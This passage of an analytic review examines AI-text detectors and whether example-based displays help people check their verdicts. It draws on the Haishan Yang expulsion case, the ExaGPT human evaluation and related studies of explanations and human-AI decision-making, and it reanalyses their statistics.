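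For example, suppose a program checks two 100-word paragraphs for runs of at least five words that already exist on the web. If those runs cover 70 words of the first paragraph and 50 words of the second, the shares not found are 30% and 50%, so the second paragraph is more original by this measure. Lu and colleagues report that the index was on average 66.2% higher for professional writers than for language models. This may be because a model trained on web text tends to choose wordings that many people have used before.

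They also used the index as a detector. It outperformed DetectGPT, which needs no labelled training texts, and outperformed Ghostbuster, a trained detector, on five of six kinds of text.

This is compatible with nearest-neighbour voting because ExaGPT compares how close a span is to each class, whereas the creativity index measures how much of a text could be assembled from existing phrases. But a teacher could easily misread a display of web matches, since every matched passage might come from a human writer even when the evidence suggests that a machine wrote the text.

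Professional writers are also the wrong comparison for a student. Many students rely on stock phrases, perhaps especially when writing in a second language. Louie Giray, a communication scholar at Mapúa University in the Philippines, told the student newspaper Minnesota Daily that non-native speakers often use simple sentences and basic transitions such as "In conclusion". If such phrases lower the index, the method could wrongly flag these students more often. To compare a text with human writing, the search would also need an older copy of the web, because a recent one contains a lot of machine-written text.

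### Haishan Yang's exam answers

Part of the evidence in a dispute at the University of Minnesota was a comparison with newly generated chatbot answers. Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024. He could use class materials but not AI tools. The four professors who graded the exam suspected that he had used ChatGPT, which he denies.

According to Minnesota Daily, the graders gave ChatGPT exam questions and compared its answers with Yang's. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes near-identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches. The graders also thought Yang's answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. EdScoop reports that the graders pointed to acronyms that are uncommon in his field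 but often used by tools like ChatGPT.

That last point is rightly about typicality as well as similarity, but none of these accounts mentions how often the acronyms came up in repeated ChatGPT answers or in other candidates' answers to the same question. The lack of numbers also makes the exact matches hard to assess, since a shared run of four technical words would mean little, while a run of fifteen would be difficult to explain by chance.

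One of the graders, Peter Huckfeldt, wrote that the similarities seemed "extremely unlikely to be coincidental". He may well have been right, but there are explanations other than coincidence or cheating in the exam. Two texts can resemble each other because they draw on the same literature. A candidate who had prepared with a chatbot could also reproduce its phrases from memory, and according to LCW, the graders concluded that Yang had probably used ChatGPT to draft practice answers as well.

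Yang disputes the comparison, alleging that one professor, Hannah Neprash, removed a summary paragraph, a header and bold type from the ChatGPT answer and supplied a PDF instead of a link that others could open. Neprash declined to comment, citing student privacy law. A February 2025 court filing called the removal of the bold type and summary paragraph trivial. Removing a paragraph wouldn't create matching phrases in the rest of the answer, but it could make the two answers look more alike overall. A link to the original conversation would have let Yang check for changes and see the exact prompt.

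He also argued that AI detection methods are less reliable for non-native speakers of English. His advocate at the university, Roxanne Krietzman, told the hearing that the suspicious question made up 6.6% of the exam. A detector put the likelihood of AI use at 89% for that question and below 30% for other questions.

This pattern fits a student who used ChatGPT once, but a false alarm could also produce it. If an exam had 15 questions of that size, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. The graders had other reasons to suspect this answer, so the calculation applies only to the detector's score.

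An earlier incident may have affected how likely AI use seemed before the comparison. TechSpot reports that a year before the exam, Yang had handed in homework containing an instruction to rewrite text to sound like a foreign student's and not like AI. He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning but no punishment. A panel could reasonably think this made AI use in the exam more likely, but it doesn't strengthen the resemblance between the two exam answers.

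At the hearing in November 2024, Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the evidence. The panel's chair stopped the demonstration because the panel didn't create new evidence during hearings. That rule is understandable, but repeated answers would have helped in judging the comparison. The more often ChatGPT gave the disputed examples, the less surprising the match would be if Yang had used it, although OpenAI might have changed the model since August.

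### What the courts decided about the comparison

The panel voted five to zero against Yang and expelled him (McKenzie, 2025, *Order of Dismissal*). According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel concluded that he had more likely than not used AI. It relied on the graders' ability to recognize AI-written work, and on irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, rather than on AI-detection evidence. The comparison with ChatGPT may still have influenced the panel through the graders' testimony, since it was one of their reasons for suspecting him.

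Yang sued Neprash and three other university officials in federal court, arguing that they had violated his constitutional right to due process. The court dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. To win on substantive due process, which protects people from arbitrary government decisions, Yang had to show that the officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms. LCW reports that he did not. On procedural due process, the court held that he had received notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. It also found the procedural claims premature because he still had remedies under Minnesota law.

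LCW says the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which would allow him to file it again. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025), a legal news notice, says the court dismissed the substantive claim with prejudice, which would prevent him from filing that claim again. Both could be partly right if the court dismissed only the substantive claim with prejudice.

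The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. Yang had objected that the panel admitted unreliable evidence, including AI-generated material and an AI-probability score. He also complained that the university gave him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. Brown reports that the court found the university had not violated its procedures and noted that Yang had known about the AI evidence for months. It held that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding.

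Under that standard, judges ask only whether the panel had enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach its conclusion, not who wrote the answers. The ruling therefore allows a panel to believe experienced graders who say they recognize AI-written work. It doesn't establish how often such graders are right, or how likely an honest candidate is to match ChatGPT as closely as Yang did.

Yang also filed a complaint about the university's handling of his data, alleging that it had let falsified evidence into his record. McKenzie, an administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in May 2025. She held that challenges to the record's accuracy belonged in a different procedure and that her tribunal could not overturn the finding of AI use.

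*AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, contrasts Yang's case with the one at Adelphi, where the professor used a detector, but Yang's hearing also included a detector score. The universities differed more clearly in how they treated the students' own evidence. Adelphi ignored the two detector results in the student's favour, whereas Minnesota let Yang's advocate question witnesses and present exhibits, though the chair stopped the demonstration. When Brown reported the appeal decision in February 2026, some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open.

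## Whether matches help people check a detector's verdict

A match may be good evidence of who wrote a text, but it helps a teacher only if she can use it to tell when a detector is right and when it is wrong. Verification tasks test this directly by having people judge whether a verdict is correct.

### What a verification task measures

A detector has only two possible verdicts, so anyone who judges a verdict right or wrong is also judging who wrote the text. Someone who calls a "machine" verdict wrong is saying that a person wrote it. A participant can therefore ignore the evidence, decide who wrote the text by reading it, and check whether the detector agrees. If she is right about 90% of the texts, she scores 90% whatever evidence she is shown. People vary a lot in this ability. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), experts were highly accurate without any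 help, while nonexperts did about as well as chance.

Some researchers instead ask people to predict what the classifier will do. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) did this with 36 computer science students in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. The students looked at a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its decisions on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the decisions on the second set again. LIME, like SHAP, marks influential words, while Anchor gives if-then rules.

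| Explanation | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% |

Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant, yet the students rated LIME the most useful of the three, so people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them.

Schoenegger and colleagues say they did not measure how well people detect machine-written text. A student could predict a detector's decisions perfectly without knowing which were wrong. But being able to predict a detector can help someone judge its verdicts. A teacher who has learned that a detector tends to flag any text containing "delve" has a reason to doubt its flag on an essay that uses the word.

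Two explainable detectors from 2026 were tested in other ways. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) present a detector that marks passages and gives a written reason for each, so that a professor can judge for herself. They compared its explanations with human annotations on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, and report an average win rate of 72.3%. In *NotAI.AI* (2026), language models judged whether 500 explanations matched the detector's evidence, which the paper distinguishes from whether the detector was right. A clear and faithful explanation of a wrong verdict could do well in both tests. Koike and colleagues deserve credit for asking people to check the verdicts, which they say earlier work had overlooked.

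### Comparisons that isolate the examples

One score from a verification task can't show what the examples contributed. For that, researchers need groups of participants who see progressively more:

| What participants see | What the added information can change |
|---|---|
| The text | (starting point: unaided judgement) |
| The text and the verdict | Effect of knowing the verdict |
| The text, the verdict, similarity scores and label counts | Effect of the numbers |
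| All of these and the matching passages | Effect of the passages themselves |

The first group doesn't see the detector's verdict, but its members can still judge who wrote each text, and researchers can score their answers in the same way.

The third group is easy to leave out. Its members would see only summary figures, for instance that eight of a span's ten matches were machine-written and that their average similarity was 0.90. If they did as well as people who read the passages, reading the passages would add nothing, and a teacher would not have to read up to 300 of them.

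González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, included this kind of comparison in a study of a question-answering system. Some participants heard only the system's answer. Others also heard its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to better match how often the system was right. Further groups got evidence based on Wikipedia as well as the answer and confidence. Spoken evidence helped people more than confidence alone, but it also often misled them into accepting wrong answers.

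Showing people the verdict can bias their answers. For this reason, *HIVE* (2021), a method for testing explanations of image classifiers, uses two separate tasks. In the agreement task, which measures confirmation bias, people see one prediction with its explanation. In the distinction task, they see four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and pick the correct one. The distinction task is hard to adapt to nearest-neighbour detectors, which have the same set of matches whichever verdict they reach. A researcher could instead show people the matches without the verdict and ask who wrote the text.

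### Four annotators and four displays

Koike and colleagues ran a verification task on ExaGPT and the three other explainable detectors in their comparison. The annotators were a master's student, a doctoral student and two researchers, all with a background in natural language processing. None of them was an author of the paper, and they included native and non-native speakers of English.

For each detector, the annotators judged 96 verdicts, half of them wrong. Each annotator judged 24 of these, one right and one wrong for each of the twelve combinations of four text sources and three language models. No two annotators judged the same verdicts.

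ExaGPT's display had coloured spans, each with its ten matches. The other three worked as follows:

- For RoBERTa, SHAP coloured passages red if they pushed the verdict towards "machine" and blue if they pushed it towards "human", with darker shades for larger effects. Pointing at a passage brought up its contribution as a number.
- For LR-GLTR, each word's colour showed how high a language model ranked it among the possible next words. Green meant one of the top ten, yellow the top 100, red the top 1,000 and purple anything lower. More green suggested machine writing.
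- For DNA-GPT, blue marked phrases that the text shared with newly generated endings.

These colour codes conflict. Blue suggested a human writer in RoBERTa's display and a machine in ExaGPT's and DNA-GPT's. Green suggested a machine in LR-GLTR's display but neither a human nor a machine in ExaGPT's. If the same four people switched between all the displays, as the description implies, some of their mistakes may have come from mixing up the colours.

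The annotators were right most often with ExaGPT. Koike and colleagues report only the percentages, but with 96 verdicts per detector, each percentage corresponds to one possible count. The intervals and p-values below follow from those counts, on the assumption that all answers were independent:

| Detector | Right answers out of 96 | Accuracy | 95% interval | p-value for difference from ExaGPT |
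|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaGPT | 59 | 61.5% | 51.5% to 70.6% | – |
| LR-GLTR | 55 | 57.3% | 47.3% to 66.7% | 0.56 |
| DNA-GPT | 51 | 53.1% | 43.2% to 62.8% | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa with SHAP | 46 | 47.9% | 38.2% to 57.8% | 0.06 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays were equally helpful. None of the three p-values is below the usual 5% level. ExaGPT's lead over LR-GLTR is four answers, and the data are compatible with anything from an 18-point advantage for ExaGPT to a 10-point disadvantage.

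Koike and colleagues conclude that ExaGPT's evidence is more interpretable than that of the other detectors. They also suggest that its lead over DNA-GPT shows the value of matching on meaning as well as on shared wording. Both claims could be true, but a lead of eight answers out of 96 is weak evidence for the second, especially as the two displays differ in other ways. For example, DNA-GPT's display contains no human-written matches.

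The evidence that readers did better than guessing is slightly stronger for ExaGPT, because only its interval lies entirely above 50%. This doesn't show that ExaGPT is reliably better than LR-GLTR, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

### What the 96 answers leave open

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the 96 answers came from only four people. A total of 59 correct answers could be split 15, 15, 15 and 14, or 21, 14, 12 and 12. In the second case, one person was good at the task and two were guessing, so the total would be much weaker evidence about how a fifth person would do.

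Statisticians allow for this by reducing the effective number of answers. If each person gives m answers, and answers by the same person have a correlation ρ, the number of answers is divided by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With m = 24 and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 2.15, so the 96 answers carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. ExaGPT's interval then runs from about 47% to 74%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. This correlation may affect the comparisons between detectors less, because a person who is good at spotting machine text has that advantage with every display. Koike and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that they are releasing all the human annotations, which would let other researchers check how much the four people differed.

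The annotators also judged different texts for different detectors, which is hard to avoid when half of each detector's verdicts must be wrong, because detectors make different mistakes. Some mistakes are easier to spot than others. RoBERTa ranked the texts almost perfectly and did badly mainly because its threshold was in the wrong place, so its wrong verdicts may have been different in kind from ExaGPT's. The 13.6-point gap between the two detectors could reflect the displays, the texts or both.

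The study had no group without examples, so it can't show how well the same people would have done by reading the texts alone. No one saw only the verdicts either, though a verdict alone may have been surprisingly informative here. According to the paper's first version, Koike and colleagues took the right and wrong verdicts at the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, a detector rarely flags human writing, so nearly all its mistakes are machine-written texts it missed.

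Take ExaGPT's 92.7% accuracy on ChatGPT's texts. In 1,000 verdicts on equal numbers of human and machine texts, they divide like this:

| | Verdict "machine" | Verdict "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 432 | 495 |
| Wrong | 5 | 68 |

A participant who accepted every "machine" verdict and rejected every "human" one, without reading anything, would be correct about 432 of the 927 right verdicts (47%) and 68 of the 73 wrong ones (93%). In a task with equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, she would score 70%. Across all twelve combinations of source and model, this rule would give an average score of about 66%, higher than the 61.5% that people achieved with ExaGPT's examples.

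This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate was 1% on the study's texts and that the researchers picked right and wrong verdicts at random. The annotators may never have thought of the rule. Even so, 50% is the wrong benchmark for the evidence, because annotators could have scored well above that using the verdict alone.

If those assumptions hold, only about four to six of ExaGPT's 48 wrong verdicts would have been human-written texts that it flagged as AI-generated. Mistakes of this kind can lead to students being falsely accused, but four to six cases are too few to show much about whether the examples help readers notice them.

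Both versions of the paper report the same accuracy for the human judgements but different accuracy for ExaGPT itself, so the annotators probably judged verdicts from the earlier run. They also saw passages from a well-matched datastore, which a teacher may not have.

### When only 7% of the verdicts are wrong

Half the verdicts in the study were wrong, but a useful detector is right much more often than that. Koike and colleagues don't report separately how well people did on right and wrong verdicts. For a first calculation, assume that they judged 61.5% of each kind correctly, and that the detector is right 92.7% of the time. In 1,000 verdicts:

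| | Reader accepts | Reader doubts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 570 | 357 | 927 |
| Wrong verdicts | 28 | 45 | 73 |
| Total | 598 | 402 | 1,000 |

If the reader reverses every verdict she doubts, she corrects 45 mistakes and introduces 357 new ones. Accuracy would fall from the detector's 92.7% to 61.5%.

The verdicts she doubts are wrong more often than verdicts overall, at about 11% against 7.3%. If a university investigated those 402 further, it would come across 45 of the detector's 73 mistakes, whereas 402 verdicts chosen at random would include about 29. That is an improvement, but the university would have to check two in every five verdicts.

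The general condition is simple. Let a be the detector's accuracy, u the share of right verdicts that the reader accepts and v the share of wrong verdicts that she doubts. Reversing her doubts raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{v}{1-u} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The left side is a likelihood ratio: the rate at which she doubts wrong verdicts divided by the rate at which she doubts right ones. For a detector with 92.7% accuracy, it must exceed 12.7. In the calculation above, it is 0.615/0.385, or 1.6. To exceed 12.7, a reader who doubted half of the wrong verdicts would have to doubt fewer than 4% of the right ones.

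The equal split between right and wrong verdicts is only an assumption, and it matters. All four readers in this table would score 61.5% in the study:

| Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts doubted | Accuracy after reversing doubts | Share of doubted verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 80% | 45.7% | 10% |
| 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 11% |
| 80% | 43% | 77.3% | 14% |
| 100% | 23% | 94.4% | 100% |

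The last reader would do slightly better than the detector, because they would never doubt it without good reason. The first would do worse than a coin toss. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these readers, so it can't show whether the examples would help or harm in ordinary use. *QED* (2020), an earlier study in which people checked a question-answering system's answers, did report their accuracy separately for the 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

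Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which a university shouldn't do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and the detector flags 86 of those and 9 of the 900 written by people. A reader reviews only the flagged essays, accepting 61.5% of the correct flags and rejecting 61.5% of the false ones. She would clear five or six of the nine honest students but also dismiss about 33 of the 86 correct cases. This lowers accuracy, but a university that considered a false accusation more than six times as bad as a missed case would think it worthwhile. That conclusion assumes she notices 61.5% of false accusations, and the study probably included very few of them.

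### Why the matches might still help

Koike and colleagues argue that the display should work, based on a comparison of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong verdicts chosen at random. Among selected spans of ten or more tokens, the right verdicts had more long spans with very similar matches. A reader could therefore trust a verdict when long stretches of the text have close matches and doubt it when they don't.

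This mechanism is plausible, and it rests on far more data than the human evaluation. But the data don't show that the annotators noticed or used the pattern. The pattern also appears in the span lengths and similarity scores, so a program could use it to calculate a confidence figure without showing anyone a passage. This makes it even more important to test a group that sees the scores but not the passages.

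Koike and colleagues wanted annotators who could understand the technical displays of the other detectors, so that the comparison would be fair. Most teachers don't know what a SHAP value is, but they can compare two passages, so ExaGPT's advantage could be larger among them. It could also be smaller if teachers treat a resemblance like a matched source in a plagiarism report. Koike and colleagues leave other groups of users to future work.

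Koike and colleagues describe detector output as "advisory signals" for people to weigh with other information, not as proof that justifies a penalty, and they don't recommend using the display to settle cases. Even a small improvement in noticing mistakes could be useful when the output is only advisory, but it is still unclear whether the passages provide one.

### A trial that could measure the benefit

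A better trial would use one detector and vary only the display. Each text would appear with the same verdict in every condition, and each reader would see it in only one. The participants should be teachers, and the texts should include the output of current language models and student essays, some of kinds the datastore covers poorly.

The researchers could use equal numbers of right "machine", wrong "machine", right "human" and wrong "human" verdicts, so that the verdict alone would give no clue to whether it was right. Wrong "machine" verdicts would be the hardest to collect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the researchers would need about 10,000 essays known to be written by people to get 100 such verdicts.

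Participants would also need to know how often the detector is wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. That information includes how common each outcome is and how the researchers will score the answers. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

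A reader who believes that a detector is right 92.7% of the time should accept its verdict unless the evidence against it has a likelihood ratio above 12.7. In a test where half the verdicts are wrong, this sensible policy could leave her score near 50%. If she knew that half were wrong, she would doubt a verdict whenever the evidence was even slightly against it, and her score could rise without her understanding the examples any better. The raters in *QED* knew that the system was wrong "about half of the time", but Koike and colleagues don't mention telling their annotators anything similar.

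Scoring also affects when people should accept an answer. González and colleagues paid people 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, deducted 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and paid nothing for rejecting an answer, so it made sense to accept any answer that was more likely right than wrong. A penalty of $1.35 would be more realistic for "machine" verdicts, because accepting would then earn money on average only if the reader was more than 90% sure.

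Asking readers for the probability that a machine wrote each text would be more informative. A proper scoring rule gives people the best average score if they report what they really believe. One such rule subtracts the square of the error, so a reader who answers 80% loses 0.04 points if a machine wrote the text and 0.64 if a person did. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers can then apply a different proper rule to the same answers. In a detector trial, they could see what would happen if, for example, teachers acted only on probabilities above 95%, without running the experiment again.

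Probabilities would also show whether the examples make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a study of fact-checking, people who saw no evidence had low confidence. Those who saw retrieved passages or written explanations were more confident, and their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. If similar passages also made teachers more confident in wrong judgments, false accusations could become harder to overturn.

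The trial would need many more than four readers. If answers were independent, researchers would need about 350 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. If each reader gives 24 answers, with the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, they would need about 760 answers per condition, from 32 readers. Detecting a difference as small as the one between ExaGPT and LR-GLTR would take about 195 readers per condition.

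Numbers of roughly that size are feasible. González and colleagues recruited 75 people for each of seven conditions and gave each person 40 questions, half with wrong answers. They preregistered their hypotheses and their decision to discard each person's first four answers as practice. They counted separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect answers.

They removed questions on which the system was right but its evidence failed to support the answer. Doing the same in a detector trial would be a mistake, because teachers will see correct verdicts accompanied by unconvincing passages, and leaving those cases out would make the examples look more helpful than they are.

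A trial with half the verdicts wrong also can't show how people behave when mistakes are rare. At the detector's real error rate, a teacher checking 24 verdicts would see fewer than two wrong ones, and after several correct verdicts in a row she might stop reading the passages. A second, longer part of the trial could use the real rate and record whether she still opens the passages.

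## Whether examples help people with other judgements about text

The ExaGPT study had no group that saw the detector's verdicts without evidence, so it couldn't measure what the examples added. Researchers have made that comparison for other judgements about text, and the study closest to judging authorship is one of fake hotel reviews.

### Genuine and invented hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had invented the deceptive ones for an earlier study. People wrote all the reviews, but the task was still to judge where a text came from.

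The classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, and it classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each participant practised on three reviews, learned the right answers, and then judged 20 of the 320. Lai and Tan assigned 80 people to each display, which gave them 1,600 answers per display.

For the example display, a program searched the training data for the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one. Participants always saw one of each, so the pair did not reveal the classifier's prediction, whereas the labels on ExaGPT's ten matches nearly reveal its prediction. Participants had to decide for themselves which example was closer to the review they were judging. The examples were also post hoc: they played no part in the prediction, because the classifier uses only word weights.

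People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who also saw the two similar reviews did not do significantly better. With 1,600 answers per group, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights led to a small but statistically significant improvement. The better of two highlighting styles did not clearly beat the examples (p = 0.069).

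Lai and Tan suggest that reading two more reviews is tiring and that people find it hard to judge how similar texts are. The group with examples took the longest, at 14.4 minutes on average.

Other groups saw the classifier's verdict. The last column of this table is a calculation explained below:

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy | Share of verdicts to accept at random for the same accuracy |
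|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 61.9% | 66% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 77% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% | 80% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 83% |

The verdict alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points over the review alone, and the examples added another 7.8. If answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval for the gain from the examples is about 3 to 12 points, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

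### More accurate, or only more trusting

The examples barely helped people by themselves but helped a lot when added to a verdict, which is odd. They may have helped people see which verdicts were wrong. Or they may have made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, which helps when the classifier is much better than its users.

If a classifier is right in a share a of cases, and a reader accepts a share t of its verdicts without any idea which are wrong, the reader's accuracy is

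$$a\,t + (1-a)(1-t)$$

With a = 0.87, accepting 66% of the verdicts gives 61.9%, and accepting 77% gives 69.7%. So the gain from examples could occur even if people got no better at spotting mistakes.

Lai and Tan also report that people shown the highlighted words followed the verdict 78.7% of the time. Together with the accuracy of 72.5%, this implies that people accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

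The paper's text gives no such figure for the examples. Lai and Tan compare how often participants in five groups followed right and wrong verdicts. All five groups followed right verdicts more often, but the difference was significant in only two, neither of which was the example group. One of those two groups saw words highlighted at random, so the choice of highlighted words can't have been what helped its members notice mistakes.

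Random highlighting also made people follow the verdict significantly more often than no highlighting did. No group saw a verdict beside two randomly chosen reviews, so some of the 7.8 points could come from having something extra on the screen, whether or not it resembled the review.

In Lai and Tan's study, even people who were falsely told that the classifier was about 50% accurate did significantly better than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed the advantage. A university that tells teachers how often its detector errs would probably do better to give counts as well as percentages.

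How much extra trust helps readers depends on how often the classifier is right. If 87% of its verdicts are right, raising the share that readers accept from 66% to 77% improves their accuracy by 7.8 points. The gain is only 1.4 points if 56.5% are right, as with ExaGPT when its datastore held the wrong kind of text. In both cases, the share of wrong verdicts that readers accept also rises by 11 points, and some of those verdicts could be false accusations.

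### Biographies and incomes

A smaller study had a more encouraging result. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar examples led to complementary performance, meaning people using the model did better than either people or the model alone.

The study used two tasks, with 13 participants in each. In one, people read an online biography and chose whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. In the other, they saw a table of details about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The second task involved no prose but followed the same procedure.

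Most of the 26 participants had graduate degrees, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. After five practice items with answers, they judged 16 items unaided. They then judged the same 16 in a new order with the model's predictions, thinking aloud. For eight of the items they saw feature weights from LIME, shown as coloured words in the biographies. For the other eight they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it.

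The models were right about 75.4% of biographies and 80.8% of income profiles in ordinary tests. To have more mistakes to study, Chen and colleagues gave each participant ten items that the model got right and six that it got wrong, which made it 62.5% accurate:

| | Biographies | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with prediction and feature weights | 64.4% | 60.6% |
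| People with prediction and similar examples | 71.2% | 71.1% |

Participants did more than copy the true label of the nearest neighbour, which would have scored only 60% and 63%. The gain with examples over unaided judgement had a p-value of 0.04 for biographies and 0.07 for incomes. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and advise readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values, which is sensible with 13 people per task.

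Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the gain over unaided judgement combines the effects of the prediction, the examples and a second look at the same items. The comparison between examples and feature weights is cleaner because both came with a prediction.

Chen and colleagues break the answers down by whether the model was right. Adding the two tasks together gives this:

| What people saw | Right answers when the model was right | Right answers when the model was wrong |
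|---|---|---|
| Item only | 70% | 44% |
| Prediction and feature weights | 88% | 21% |
| Prediction and similar examples | 88% | 44% |

When the model was right, people gave 114 right answers out of 130 with either display. Examples helped more only on the items that the model got wrong, where people gave 34 right answers out of 78 with examples and 16 with feature weights. Unlike the results on hotel reviews, these are direct evidence that examples can help people resist a wrong verdict better than another kind of explanation does.

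The complementary performance is less secure, because it depends on the 62.5%. If the models had been as accurate as in ordinary tests, and people had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, people with examples would have done about the same as the model alone. They would have scored 75.8% on biographies, against the model's 75.4%, and 80.7% on incomes, against 80.8%.

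### Neighbours that the model misclassified

Participants often grew suspicious when the model's predictions for the two neighbours were also wrong, which helped them catch its mistakes. This is probably the most useful result for someone designing a detector's display. The model was wrong about both neighbours in 23 of the 78 decisions in which it had misjudged the item itself, and in none of the 130 in which it had judged the item correctly. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 in which the model had misjudged the item.

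A program could use the same signal. In the income task, reversing the model's prediction whenever it had misclassified both neighbours would have scored 75%, slightly more than the 71.1% people scored. This comparison favours the program because the rule was derived from the same data it was tested on. Still, the neighbours may have helped mainly by showing how reliable the model was on similar items, which a warning message could also do.

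ExaGPT's display gives the true label of each matching passage but not whether the detector would have classified the passage's source text correctly. Its developers could find this out by removing each text from the datastore in turn and running the detector on it. A teacher might then see that ExaGPT had wrongly flagged four of the human-written texts most like a student's essay, which would be a good reason to doubt a flag on the essay.

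Participants' comments suggest two other advantages of examples. People could read a biography before looking at the examples, whereas coloured words drew their attention at once. One participant said the highlighting made them "think less". The examples also taught people useful facts. Another participant first took somebody for a psychologist, then noticed that an organization in the biography also appeared in one of the examples, learned that it had to do with teaching, and changed the answer to "teacher".

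That second advantage may not carry over to authorship. A shared organization or subject in two biographies is real evidence about a profession, but a shared topic is only weak evidence of who wrote an essay.

### Examples studied before the task

People can also learn from labelled examples before they start judging. Lai and Tan saw signs of this in their three practice reviews. The display highlighted many uses of "my" in one of them, a deceptive review, and a participant later explained, "I tried to match the pattern from the example." Lai and Tan suspect that highlighting might not have helped at all without the practice reviews, and they recommend teaching people what an explanation means before asking them to use it.

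Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested longer lessons on the same kind of hotel reviews in *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"*. Some lessons gave guidelines from scientific papers, and others gave selected training examples with explanations. The researchers report that such lessons improved people's judgements, both with and without help during the task. However, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes the increase as not significant in the conditions where people also had AI predictions.

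In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, from human writing. They then tried training readers briefly with detailed instructions, annotated examples, or pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy rose to 55% at best and did not improve significantly across the stories, news articles and recipes tested.

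On this evidence, a short lesson does not replace experience. Frequent users of language models do well without help, perhaps because they have learned from far more text than a lesson can include. People who are good at noticing such patterns may also be more likely to become experts.

One clear advantage of studying examples beforehand, instead of retrieving them for each case, is that a wrong flag doesn't come with ten similar passages that make it look convincing. The examples can still teach teachers something false about machine writing. They also give no information about the essay being judged, and somebody has to update them as language models change.

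### The average over 27 articles

The results of single studies can differ because of their tasks, their participants or luck. In a meta-analysis, Haag statistically combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In these studies, people classified something with the help of AI and an explanation. Haag compared them with people who had no help, and with people who had the AI's advice but no explanation.

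The studies used different tasks and scales, so Haag expressed each difference as a standardized mean difference, in the version known as Hedges' g:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}\left(1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average accuracies of the two groups, s is the standard deviation of individual accuracies, and N is the total number of people in the two groups. The part in brackets is a small correction for studies with few participants. If s is 12 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 6 points.

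Advice with an explanation had an average effect of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76) compared with no help. Adding an explanation had an average effect of only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) compared with advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. The effects for the hotel reviews were in the same direction but differed in size.

Haag also separated the second comparison by type of explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the item that would change the verdict:

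| Explanation added to AI advice | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
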